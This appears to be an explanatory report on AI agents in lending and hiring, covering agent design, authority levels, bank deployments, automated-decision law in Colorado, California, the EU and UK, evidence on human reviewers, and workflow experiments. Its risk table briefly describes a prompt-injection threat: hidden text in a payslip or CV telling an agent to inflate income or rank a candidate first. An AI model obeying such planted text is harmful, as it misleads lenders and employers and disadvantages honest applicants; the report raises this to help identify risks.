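# Identifying and Documenting the Risks of AI Agents in Lending, Hiring and Other Consequential Decisions

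## AI agents and decisions about people's loans and jobs

Lenders and employers have long used software to produce credit scores or ranked lists of candidates, while a person or a simple rule handled the remaining steps. AI agents take over more of those steps. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using other software as tools and acting on outside systems, with limited human approval of each step. An agent handling a loan application can request a missing bank statement, work out the applicant's income, write an assessment and, where the lender allows it, refuse the loan and send the letter. A recruiting agent can read CVs, rank the candidates and schedule interviews in a manager's calendar.

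Lending and hiring are standard examples of consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially affect a person's access to credit, work, housing, insurance, health care, education or a similar good. The wider term "automated decision system" covers any software, agentic or not, whose output makes or helps make a decision about a person, including a spreadsheet formula that screens out tenants. Such a system usually has a provider, which develops or supplies it, and a deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both. A deployer has to identify what can go wrong, preferably before applicants are affected, and keep a record of how it did so that a regulator can check.

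### How an agent works

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, lists four components of a single agent. The central component is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Instructions set the agent's role and limits, for example "confirm income from two documents". Tools are functions that other software performs on request, such as querying a credit bureau, reading a PDF or sending an email. Memory carries facts from one step, or one case, to the next.

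A language model alone can only return text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program sends the model the goal, the instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a next step, such as a request for a loan applicant's credit report. The program fetches the report, adds it to the text so far and calls the model again. If the report lists a debt that the application form omits, the model may next request statements on that debt. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. No programmer wrote this sequence in advance, and another applicant's file may lead to a different one.

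The older tool, a credit scorecard, works quite differently. It gives points to a fixed set of facts and adds them up:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as years in the current job, and each w is a weight that statisticians estimated from past loans. The lender approves the application if the score, S, reaches a cutoff. The same facts always give the same score, and anyone who has the weights can check the sum by hand. But the scorecard cannot gather more information, so a second job does not affect the score if the form has no box for it.

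An agent also differs from a single call to a language model. A loan officer might paste a file into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The wording may vary if she asks twice, but she chooses the input and reads the output, and nothing happens to the applicant until she acts. In an agent, the model's output at one step determines what the model reads at the next, and some steps have effects outside the system, such as sending a letter or changing a database entry. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes five features that distinguish an agent: it plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes outside systems, and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference from a language model on its own. One kind of system can also contain another, since an agent may use a scorecard as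 one of its tools.

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, gathers information through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. Under this definition, a fixed pipeline that parses and ranks CVs is not an agent, even if it is sold as one.

Organisations often split the work among several agents. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses the term "handoff" for the transfer of one agent's output to another agent as input. Orchestration is the arrangement that determines which agents act, in what order and on what information. The execution trace is the stored record of the inputs, tool calls, handoffs and outputs in one case. The workflow is the whole chain, including the fixed rules and the people in it.

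### Four levels of authority

The authority a deployer gives an agent is separate from what the agent is able to do. Han distinguishes four levels of authority and gives a credit example of each. An agent may assist by retrieving the applicant's credit data, recommend the terms of a loan, act with approval by issuing terms that a person has approved, or act autonomously by approving, denying or pricing the loan itself. The same model can be used at any of these levels. A human reviewer still makes the lending decision if the model only summarises a file, but if it may deny the loan, the bank must later be able to explain and defend what the agent did.

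Zhao and Wei use a similar scale for recruitment (observe, recommend, prepare, execute). They record permission to act separately from authority over the final employment decision, because in practice an agent may have the first without the second. An agent may contact candidates or even interview them by itself while a manager still decides whom to hire, so calling the whole system "autonomous" would be inaccurate.

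The third level is the slippery one. Approval means something when the reviewer can see what the agent saw and has time to disagree. Zhao and Wei warn of "decorative approval", and in their worked example the reviewer sees the pool of candidates, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty before the agent may send a message. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a button may be approving in name only, in which case the agent is closer to the fourth level than the organisation chart suggests. (Whether the law treats a recommendation as a decision is a further question, with its own tests.)

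### Where lenders and employers use agents

One of the better-described deployments is at TD, a large Canadian bank, which announced an agentic system for mortgages and home equity lines of credit in May 2026 (TD, 2026). The system classifies the client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income, checks the figures against some of the bank's policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriters, who assess the loan. According to TD's own early figures, preparing the memo now takes less than three minutes on average instead of 15 hours. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, adds that the agent gathers missing documents. All of this is assistance in Han's sense, although a memo that reports the wrong income can strongly influence an underwriter's assessment.

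The rest of TD's programme was still a plan in May. The bank said it had mapped every step from the client's first documents to the release of funds and would introduce agents in each one. In October TD (2026) announced two more agentic capabilities for its mortgage operations. Such an announcement is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish how many applicants' files an agent has handled.

Smaller US banks report similar uses. First Internet Bank uses agents to review federal Small Business Administration loan applications for compliance. This cut the review time from 8–10 hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that Customers Bank closed selected commercial loans in seven days in a pilot, instead of its usual 30 to 60, and that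 its parent company said in October it was scaling up the process. That article refers to AI, which may not mean an agent. The same is true of PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), which describes banks that let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

These examples mostly involve preparing, checking and closing files. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* says that many banks are deploying autonomous agents in loan underwriting as well as loan processing, which would put agents closer to the lending decision. But the trade press uses "autonomous" loosely, and the statement does not establish that the agents are allowed to refuse anyone a loan.

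The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% past the pilot stage. These figures cover every use in finance, including software engineering and customer support, so they do not show how many lenders use agents for loans. Separately, 54% of firms had AI for credit risk modelling at the pilot stage or later, but that AI could as easily be a conventional statistical model as an agent.

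The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026), which ran the survey, collected answers from 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and more than a third had 50 employees or fewer. The centre cautions that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. That would inflate the figures, though their age has the opposite effect. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking*, which tracks the AI uses that banks report, found that nearly one in three were agentic in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% a quarter earlier. Some of that increase could reflect changes in what banks report, but a rise this steep makes it unlikely that figures from last winter still describe the industry.

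There is more evidence about what hiring agents can do than about how many employers use them. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs against the job requirements, rank candidates, schedule interviews, hold a first screening chat and draft rejection emails. They write that organisations are deploying agents at scale in recruitment, among other functions, but their paper is a legal analysis of documents, not a survey of employers. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment AI but expressly do not treat them as a measure of how widely it is used. One of the larger deployments in these works, at the job site Jobindex, covered 41,390 jobs over 17 months. It used a recommender system that suggested a slate of candidates for recruiters to review. The agents in the review that search the open web for candidates were studied in benchmark tests. None of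 the 40 works establishes that an AI system can safely make the final hiring decision.

### The vocabulary of risk

People who write about AI risk give some ordinary words narrow meanings, but they don't always agree on those meanings. The table lists six of these words, each with an example from lending and one from hiring. The hiring case adapts a situation that Zhao and Wei describe, in which a system treats missing information as a negative fact.

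| Term | In lending | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: a source or state from which harm can come, with or without an attacker | A scoring model underrates applicants from certain neighbourhoods | A screening form allows "yes" or "no" for each requirement, but not "unknown" |
| Threat: a way in which someone could deliberately cause harm through the system | An applicant hides text in a payslip file that tells the agent to report a higher income | A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the agent to rank it first |
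| Failure mode: a particular way in which a part of the workflow goes wrong | The model gives a low score to someone who would have repaid | The agent enters "no" for permission to work because the CV does not mention it |
| Harm: the damage that results | She goes without the loan, or borrows elsewhere at a higher price | A qualified candidate loses the interview |
| Risk: a possible harm, described with its cause, likelihood and severity | Creditworthy people lose loans because of a skewed model; likely, and serious for each of them | Qualified people lose interviews because CVs omit a fact; likely, less serious where other vacancies exist |
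| Control: a measure that makes a risk less likely or less severe | Staff compare how borrowers with equal scores repaid in different neighbourhoods, and correct the model | The agent records "unknown" and asks the candidate |

The distinction between hazard and threat is the most useful one here. Suppose a bank trains its scoring model on ten years of its own lending decisions, and in those years its loan officers refused too many people from neighbourhoods where mostly members of one ethnic minority live. The model learns to reproduce the officers' choices and gives low scores to applicants from the same neighbourhoods. No intruder has touched the system, no applicant has forged a document, and every component runs as its engineers intended. The model is still a hazard from the day it goes into use, because its low scores keep loans from people who would have repaid them.

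A search for risks that starts by asking "who might attack us?" can miss this model entirely. Khoo and colleagues point out that frameworks with a background in cybersecurity look for threats such as poisoned data and the impersonation of agents. Their own framework also covers harm without an attacker, because its general failure modes include poor performance by the agent itself and the breakdown of a tool or resource, as well as manipulation by outsiders. They use "hazard" for the resulting impact, including biased decisions, which is nearer to "harm" in the table. Some writers also use "threat identification" to cover hazards, so anyone who compares risk documents from two organisations should check the definitions first.

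Firms can easily neglect less visible hazards such as bias. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, about two-thirds of the financial firms did not monitor their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination. A firm that doesn't monitor for these problems will probably not hear about them from the people it turned down, because each person sees only their own refusal.

Controls rarely remove a risk altogether, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Some controls make failures rarer, while others, such as a kill switch that lets staff stop a system at once, limit the damage after a failure has started. In a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, reported in American Banker, 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. Those banks may still have kill switches, although the article's headline suggests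 they don't.

### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications for personal loans a month and handles them with three agents. A retrieval agent collects each applicant's file, which contains the application form, payslips, bank statements and a credit report. A risk agent reads the file and writes a one-page summary. A decider agent uses that summary to approve the loan, decline it or refer the case to a member of staff. If it approves or declines the loan, it also sends the letter. Staff see only the referred cases.

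The invented lender's first two agents do much the same work as TD's system, but their memo goes to another agent instead of an underwriter. That agent acts autonomously on every application it does not refer.

One applicant earns $2,400 a month from her main job and $900 from a second job at weekends. With the new loan, her debt payments would come to $1,080 a month. The lender's policy allows payments of up to 40% of income, and hers would be about 33% of her full income of $3,300. The retrieval agent collects the payslips for both jobs, but the risk agent's summary mentions only the first. The decider agent divides $1,080 by $2,400, gets 45% and declines the loan. It writes to tell her that her debts are too high for her income.

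The decider agent calculated correctly from the summary it received, but the summary left out evidence in the lender's file that would have changed the result. Nobody attacked the system. The failure mode is this omission, and the harm is a refusal that the lender's policy did not call for. Because the agent declined the case instead of referring it, no member of staff opened the file, and the lender has no particular reason to look unless the applicant complains.

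## When an agent's output counts as a decision

When the invented lender's decider agent declines a loan and sends the letter, it has made a decision. The risk agent is harder to classify. It didn't decline the loan, but the applicant would have received it if the agent's summary had included one more line about her second job. The distinction matters because most laws on automated decisions give applicants rights such as notice or human review only if the system's part in the decision passes some threshold.

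A system makes a decision if its output takes effect without a person choosing the result. It supports a decision if a person chooses the result and consults the output in doing so. It influences a decision if the result would have been different without the output. A system can support a decision without influencing it, as when an underwriter reads a score and then ignores it.

A lender can measure how an agent's recommendations influence its staff by comparing many decisions made with and without them. It can't do this from a single application, because nobody can observe what the staff would have decided otherwise. Suppose staff decide 2,000 applications and see the agent's recommendation in a random half of them. If they decline 300 of the 1,000 applications with a recommendation and 200 of the 1,000 without, the recommendations raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. None of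 the laws discussed below requires this experiment, and each relies on something easier to check, such as the form of the output, the person's role or the system's purpose.

### Colorado: did the output matter?

Colorado comes closest to a test of influence. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers a system if it "materially influences" a consequential decision. The system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

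The 2024 Act used the phrase "substantial factor", which "likely set a higher bar", according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The legislature removed that phrase, but one of the two readings of "de minimis" in the Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would bring it back. Under Standard 1, a factor would be too small to count only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, any factor short of a "substantial factor" could be too small, especially if independent information played a significantly larger role.

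The two readings lead to different results in close cases. Suppose an underwriter spends an hour on an applicant's full file, can't make up her mind, and lets a low AI score tip her towards refusal. Standard 1 covers that score. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that the file played a much larger role. The Department chose Standard 2 in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) approved of that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

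Both August versions also contained a presumption that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw a score or recommendation about the person and the decision was consistent with it. The deployer had to show otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since it also covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. His logic is right, because two competent judges of the same file will usually agree. But a presumption only determines who must provide evidence, and the deployer has nearly all of it. A rejected applicant cannot know what was on the underwriter's screen. Standard 1 also included a good way to rebut the presumption, which was to show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output became available.

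The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, interprets the rules to mean that the state now assumes a match score mattered if the recruiter saw it. An employer can rebut this assumption with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree.

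The October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal, but a cut-off is independent of an AI output only if the number that goes into it is independent too. The invented lender's policy caps debt payments at 40% of income, and the agents supplied the wrong income. This weakens any argument the lender might make that it turned the applicant down because of its policy and that the agents merely applied it.

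### California, the EU and the UK: what did the person do?

California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Reviewers count as involved only if they understand the output and how to use it, analyse it together with the other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision based on that analysis.

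California's threshold is much higher than Colorado's, and CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, cited the gap when it asked Colorado to narrow its rules. An agent whose recommendations change a tenth of all lending decisions is outside California's rules if a qualified underwriter reviews every case properly. Colorado would presume that the same agent is covered, and the lender would have to produce evidence about the review.

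Colorado also has an older test like California's in its privacy law, which distinguishes "solely automated", "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. Consumers can opt out of the first two, but a company may refuse an opt-out from the third. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) points out that the new Act does not explain how it fits with the privacy law, so a lender may have to classify the same workflow separately under each.

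In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance where the automated decision is necessary for a contract. The word "solely" seemed to let a bank easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the automated decision.

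In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it gave her only general information, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

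The ruling matters for workflows with several agents because it means that an earlier step can be the decision even when someone else takes the last one, and that the provider of a score may be the party that decided. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it is unclear how far the ruling applies when refusal is less frequent. It is also unsettled whether the ruling extends from a probability to prose such as the risk agent's summary, though the Court's reasoning about the gap fits both. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, keeping the word "solely" but allowing a contract to justify an automated decision even where a human could have made it.

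The UK's rewritten version, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A person's signature alone should therefore not be enough to count as meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act also made it easier for organisations to use most solely automated decisions if they offer safeguards, so the test often determines which protections people get rather than whether the decision is allowed.

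### The EU AI Act: what is the system for?

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose. An annex lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and the evaluation of people's creditworthiness. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act does not define "agent" and regulates agents like any other AI system.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects deviations from earlier human decisions without replacing those decisions, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. At first sight, the last condition would exempt most of the agents banks have announced so far, since they prepare files for underwriters.

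But the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, reliability or performance at work. An agent that assesses whether an applicant's income is steady enough for a loan is evaluating her economic situation, and one that ranks CVs is predicting performance at work. Most lending and hiring agents that would otherwise qualify for the exemption are therefore excluded from it, and the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would not change this.

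### Four hard cases

The table gives the likely result for four agents. Several entries are interpretations of the texts, because courts have not yet ruled on similar cases.

| What the agent does | Colorado | California | GDPR and UK law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a loan file for an underwriter | Outside, unless the summary contains a score or an opinion | Outside if the underwriter also analyses other relevant information and can disagree | Outside, unless the underwriter relies heavily on the summary | High-risk if it evaluates the applicant |
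| Chooses whom to invite to apply | Unclear | Probably outside | Depends on what people lose by not being invited | High-risk in recruitment; less clear in lending |
| Schedules interviews and drops people who do not reply | Covered once it drops someone | Covered if no person reviews the removal | Probably covered if no person is involved | May qualify as a narrow procedural task |
| Answers customers' questions and begins to quote credit terms | Covered if the lender intends or accepts the quotes | Unclear for prices, covered for refusals | Covered if the quotes take effect and matter enough | High-risk if it is meant to evaluate creditworthiness |

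Colorado excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The Colorado Department of Law proposed in August to count any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, and a summary containing one would fall outside the exclusion. On this reading, "income: $2,400 a month" is a summary and "income appears unstable" is an inference. The hypothetical lender cannot use the exclusion because its summary goes to another agent without human review.

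If the lender replaces the decider agent with an underwriter who reads only the summary, she declines the loan for the same wrong reason, because the summary still omits the second job. But the summary contains no score, recommendation or opinion, so the lender has a good argument that the Act does not apply. This is the weakest point in Colorado's test, since an omission can lead to a declined loan just as a low score can. California's test handles the case better, because a reviewer who never looks beyond the summary has not analysed the other relevant information.

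A recruiting agent searches 5,000 online profiles and invites 50 people to apply. The other 4,950 never learn that the job existed, so none of them will complain. Colorado's law covers decisions about "selection for" an employment opportunity but excludes advertising, marketing and search, so a lawyer could argue that it covers the invitations or that it excludes them. California's rules apply to the provision or denial of an opportunity, and it is hard to argue that someone who never applied was denied one. The AI Act is clearer because its list of high-risk uses expressly includes targeted job advertisements. The list has no matching entry for loan offers, so an agent that selects whom to approach about a loan is high-risk only if it evaluates their creditworthiness.

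Colorado exempts routine scheduling only if it doesn't materially influence who is selected. An agent might email a candidate to arrange an interview, then mark her as withdrawn if she doesn't reply within three days. Sending the email is routine, but marking her as withdrawn is a selection decision, and she could lose her chance at the job because the email went to her spam folder. Crenshaw asked Colorado to exclude fixed "if-then" rules from the law entirely, which could exempt this agent even though no person had looked at the candidate.

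The scheduler is more likely than the other three agents to qualify for the AI Act's exemption. It has not evaluated anyone's abilities, so the profiling exception may not apply. But the exemption also requires that the agent not materially influence the outcome, which is difficult to show when the agent removes candidates. The employer could avoid most of the problem by having the agent list candidates who don't reply for a recruiter to call.

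**The customer-service agent** takes on a different job after the lender has classified it. Nannini and colleagues list only transparency, privacy and platform rules for an ordinary customer-service agent, but treat the same agent as high-risk if a firm integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. Colorado excludes tools that talk to consumers, provided that nobody has configured or intended the tool for consequential decisions and that an acceptable use policy prohibits such use.

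Suppose that after an update, the lender's agent starts answering "What rate would I get?" with "About 14%, based on your account". Nobody intended this and the policy forbids it, so on a literal reading the exclusion may still hold, at least until the lender honours the quotes or learns of them and lets them continue. The size of the quote also matters. In Colorado, worse terms count as a consequential decision only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access. A quote half a point too high probably would not do that, but one high enough to put the customer off might. A lender that classifies its agents only once, from the project description, will miss such a change. Nannini and colleagues advise classifying an agent by its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects.

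### Is the person who signs off the one who decides?

Most of these tests give weight to human review, which makes sense only if reviewers sometimes decide differently than they would by simply following the system. The experimental evidence on whether they do is not encouraging.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Across 1,526 scenarios, participants chose among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates whose CVs were matched for quality. Names and affinity-group memberships indicated race. In some scenarios, a simulated AI gave recommendations that favoured one racial group, while in others it gave neutral recommendations or none.

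Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This comparison answers Crenshaw's objection in this setting, because it shows that participants did not already share the AI's preferences. Some people followed biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job, which helps but falls well short of eliminating the bias.

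Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) point out in *Resume-ing Control* that their participants were not human resources professionals and that no real candidate lost a job. Experienced recruiters might resist better, but an earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, accepted its recommendations more readily and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. If this holds for agents, review will weaken as the agents improve, and the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

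Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI, for about an hour each, and asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire. The recruiters generally believed that they had the final say. But they also described using AI to define a job's qualifications, write the criteria for scoring interviews and summarise conversations with candidates, a role the researchers call an "invisible architect". A recruiter can reject every recommendation and still judge candidates by criteria that a model wrote, using notes that a model selected.

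Many of the recruiters had not freely chosen to use these tools. They described orders from management, pressure to work faster and large numbers of AI-written applications. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and the study found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills they would need to challenge the AI. The interviews cannot establish how many hiring decisions would have gone the other way. The sample was also self-selected. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, interviewed 19 of them, and found the other three participants through personal contacts and referrals.

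Financial regulators have also begun to doubt the value of keeping a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. This position has a clear advantage, because a bank that must answer for every refusal anyway gains nothing by paying someone to click "approve". But accountability applies at the level of the firm, often after the damage is done, so it does not ensure that anyone checks a particular applicant's payslips before the decision.

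Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad review, and that review works when people have time, evidence and the power to overturn the result. Colorado's legislators included much of this in their definition of "meaningful human review", which rejected applicants can request where it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it.

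A reviewer who opens the payslips of the applicant with two jobs will probably find the missing $900 within minutes, but one who sees only the summary cannot find it, however careful she is. The time available for each review depends mostly on the lender's budget. If the lender declines 300 applications a month and allows 20 minutes for each review, it needs 100 hours of staff time. At one minute each, it needs only five hours, but the reviewers will just agree with the agent.

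Evidence and authority are necessary for independent judgement, but they do not guarantee it. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had the candidates' CVs and were free to choose anyone, yet many followed the biased AI. A lender can test its reviewers' independence by having them record a provisional decision before they see the agent's, or by planting known errors in a sample of test files. If reviewers catch only 3 of 20 summaries with a missing income, then in practice the agent is making most of those decisions, even if a reviewer's name is on the letter.

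## Why the whole workflow has to be assessed

The invented lender could test its three agents separately and find nothing wrong. The retrieval agent collects every payslip, the risk agent's summaries contain no false statements, and the decider agent calculates correctly from them. Together they still refuse the applicant with two jobs, because her second income is lost in a handoff that none of the three tests covers.

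The order of the steps also matters. A check that compares the payslips with the summary would save her loan if it ran before the decision, but not if it ran after the letter had gone out. The stopping rules, which determine when the workflow closes a case, matter too. This workflow declines every application above the lender's 40% limit on debt payments. If it instead referred every case between 40% and 50% to staff, hers, at 45%, would have reached someone who could open the file.

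Zhao and Wei argue that evaluation has to cover more of the workflow as more of it is automated. Testing a model on individual pairs of a CV and a job can show how well it judges fit, but not whether the system found the right candidates. A score for the final shortlist can hide a failure at an earlier step. Tests of single components are still useful for finding the part that needs repair.

### One model, two procedures

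A researcher can test how much the procedure matters by keeping the model and the applications the same and changing the steps around them. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, did this for CV screening with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They took 200 real job postings and constructed three CVs for each, which gave 600 pairs of posting and CV. The strong CV covered at least 80% of the required skills, the borderline one covered about 60%, and the weak one had little overlap with the job.

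In the one-call procedure, the model reads the CV and the posting together and gives two scores, one from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's. The application passes if the scores average at least 0.75, so a high score on one side can make up for a low one on the other.

In the two-agent procedure, one agent sees only the CV and presents the candidate's evidence, while the other sees only the posting and asks about unmet requirements. They take turns, and fixed rules decide when to stop. An application can fail early but cannot pass before the third round, and the exchange ends after 12 rounds at most. The rules do not let one side's score make up for the other's. Before either agent reads an application, a filter rejects any CV that lists fewer than 10% of the required skills by name. It rejected 203 of the 600 applications, nine of them borderline, and no test of the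 model would reveal those nine refusals.

| Applications that passed | GPT-5.5, one call | GPT-5.5, two agents | Opus 4.7, one call | Opus 4.7, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600, first run | 200 (33.3%) | 236 (39.3%) | 204 (34.0%) | 213 (35.5%) |
| 200 strong | 192 | 186 | 189 | 184 |
| 200 borderline | 8 | 50 | 15 | 29 |
| 200 weak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 191 borderline that cleared the filter, average of three runs | 4.5% | 26.2% | 6.5% | 16.1% |

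The totals don't show that the two-agent procedure both added and dropped applications. With GPT-5.5, it added 42 borderline applications and dropped six strong ones that the single call had passed. With Opus 4.7, it added 24 applications and dropped 15. A lower pass mark could only have added applications, so the two-agent procedure is not just a more lenient version of the single call.

Gao and Jiang then lowered the pass mark for the one-call procedure until both procedures passed similar numbers of borderline applications, and compared the applications that passed in all three runs. With GPT-5.5, 55 applications passed every time under at least one procedure, but only 24 did so under both. With Opus 4.7, 36 passed every time under at least one procedure and 12 under both. Random variation does not explain the difference, because any two runs of the same procedure overlapped more than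 any two runs of different procedures. No other pass mark for the one-call procedure reproduced the two-agent selection either. Whether a borderline candidate reached a recruiter therefore depended heavily on the choice of procedure, which the candidate would never be told about.

Some of these selections also did not recur when the procedure was repeated. Gao and Jiang ran the two-agent procedure three more times on applications it had consistently selected. Of the 36 that the single call had also selected, 34 passed every time, compared with only 11 of the 20 that were specific to the two-agent procedure. The difference was clear for GPT-5.5 (24 of 24 shared selections and 7 of 12 specific ones) but uncertain for Opus 4.7 (10 of 12 and 4 of 8). Selections specific to the single call recurred more often, in 31 of 35 cases. Overall, though, the two procedures were about equally repeatable,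 with 80% of two-agent selections and 85% of single-call selections recurring.

The design cannot show which procedure is better or fairer. The applicants are fictional, so there is no job performance to compare the decisions with. Their names came from a fixed list of placeholders, the CVs stated no demographic facts, and nobody controlled for indirect signals such as the prestige of a university. GPT-5.5 also wrote the CVs that it later judged. The procedures differ in what each agent sees, how many calls they make and how they combine the scores, so the experiment cannot tie the result to any one of these differences. This last limit matters less to an employer who only wants to know whether testing the model is enough, because real workflow changes usually alter several of these things at once.

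### Long chains that stop telling cases apart

Han found a similar effect in finance, in the second of four studies. Han gave a small language model 32 invented cases, eight each from credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing, in two arrangements. In one, a single agent read the case and decided. In the other, which used ten agents, three read the case, later ones saw only earlier agents' reports, and the last one gave the verdict. With the model's randomness switched off, each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that tested only for repeatability would have passed both arrangements without detecting that disagreement.

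Han's mathematics explains part of what can go wrong in such a chain. If C is the case, S₁ the reports of the first agents and Y the verdict, then

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; S₁)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The verdict cannot reflect more about the case than the first reports contain, however capable the later agents are. The same limit applies at every later handoff. The lender's decider agent could not have recovered the missing $900 from the summary even with a much better model.

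Han then switched the randomness back on and varied the number of agents from one to 50. Consistency here means the average share of repetitions that give a case its most common verdict. It fell from 0.91 with one agent to 0.75 with five, then recovered to 0.88 with 40. The recovery is not reassuring, because the 40-agent chain had started to treat different cases alike. For example, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases.

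To detect this, Han uses a measure of differentiation:

D = −(Σ qₐ ln qₐ) / ln L

L is the number of verdicts the system may give, and qₐ is the share of cases whose most common verdict is a. D is 0 if every case gets the same verdict and 1 if the cases spread evenly over all the verdicts. In the second study, Han's average of D over the four kinds of case fell from 0.32 with one agent to 0.09 with 40.

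The fourth study repeated the test on 32 real applications for home equity credit. An ordinary statistical model had approved 10 of them, referred 10 for review and denied 12. The table shows what the small language model did with the same applications as the number of agents grew.

| Agents | Approve | Refer | Deny | Consistency | Differentiation (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
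| 2 | 3 | 22 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

With the same model and applicants, a single agent approved everybody and a workflow of 50 agents refused almost everybody. Both gave nearly uniform verdicts, so the length of the workflow is not the only cause of uniformity. With randomness turned off, the single agent repeated its output word for word and still approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 that the statistical model had denied. The two setups with the most consistent results in the table also distinguished least between applicants.

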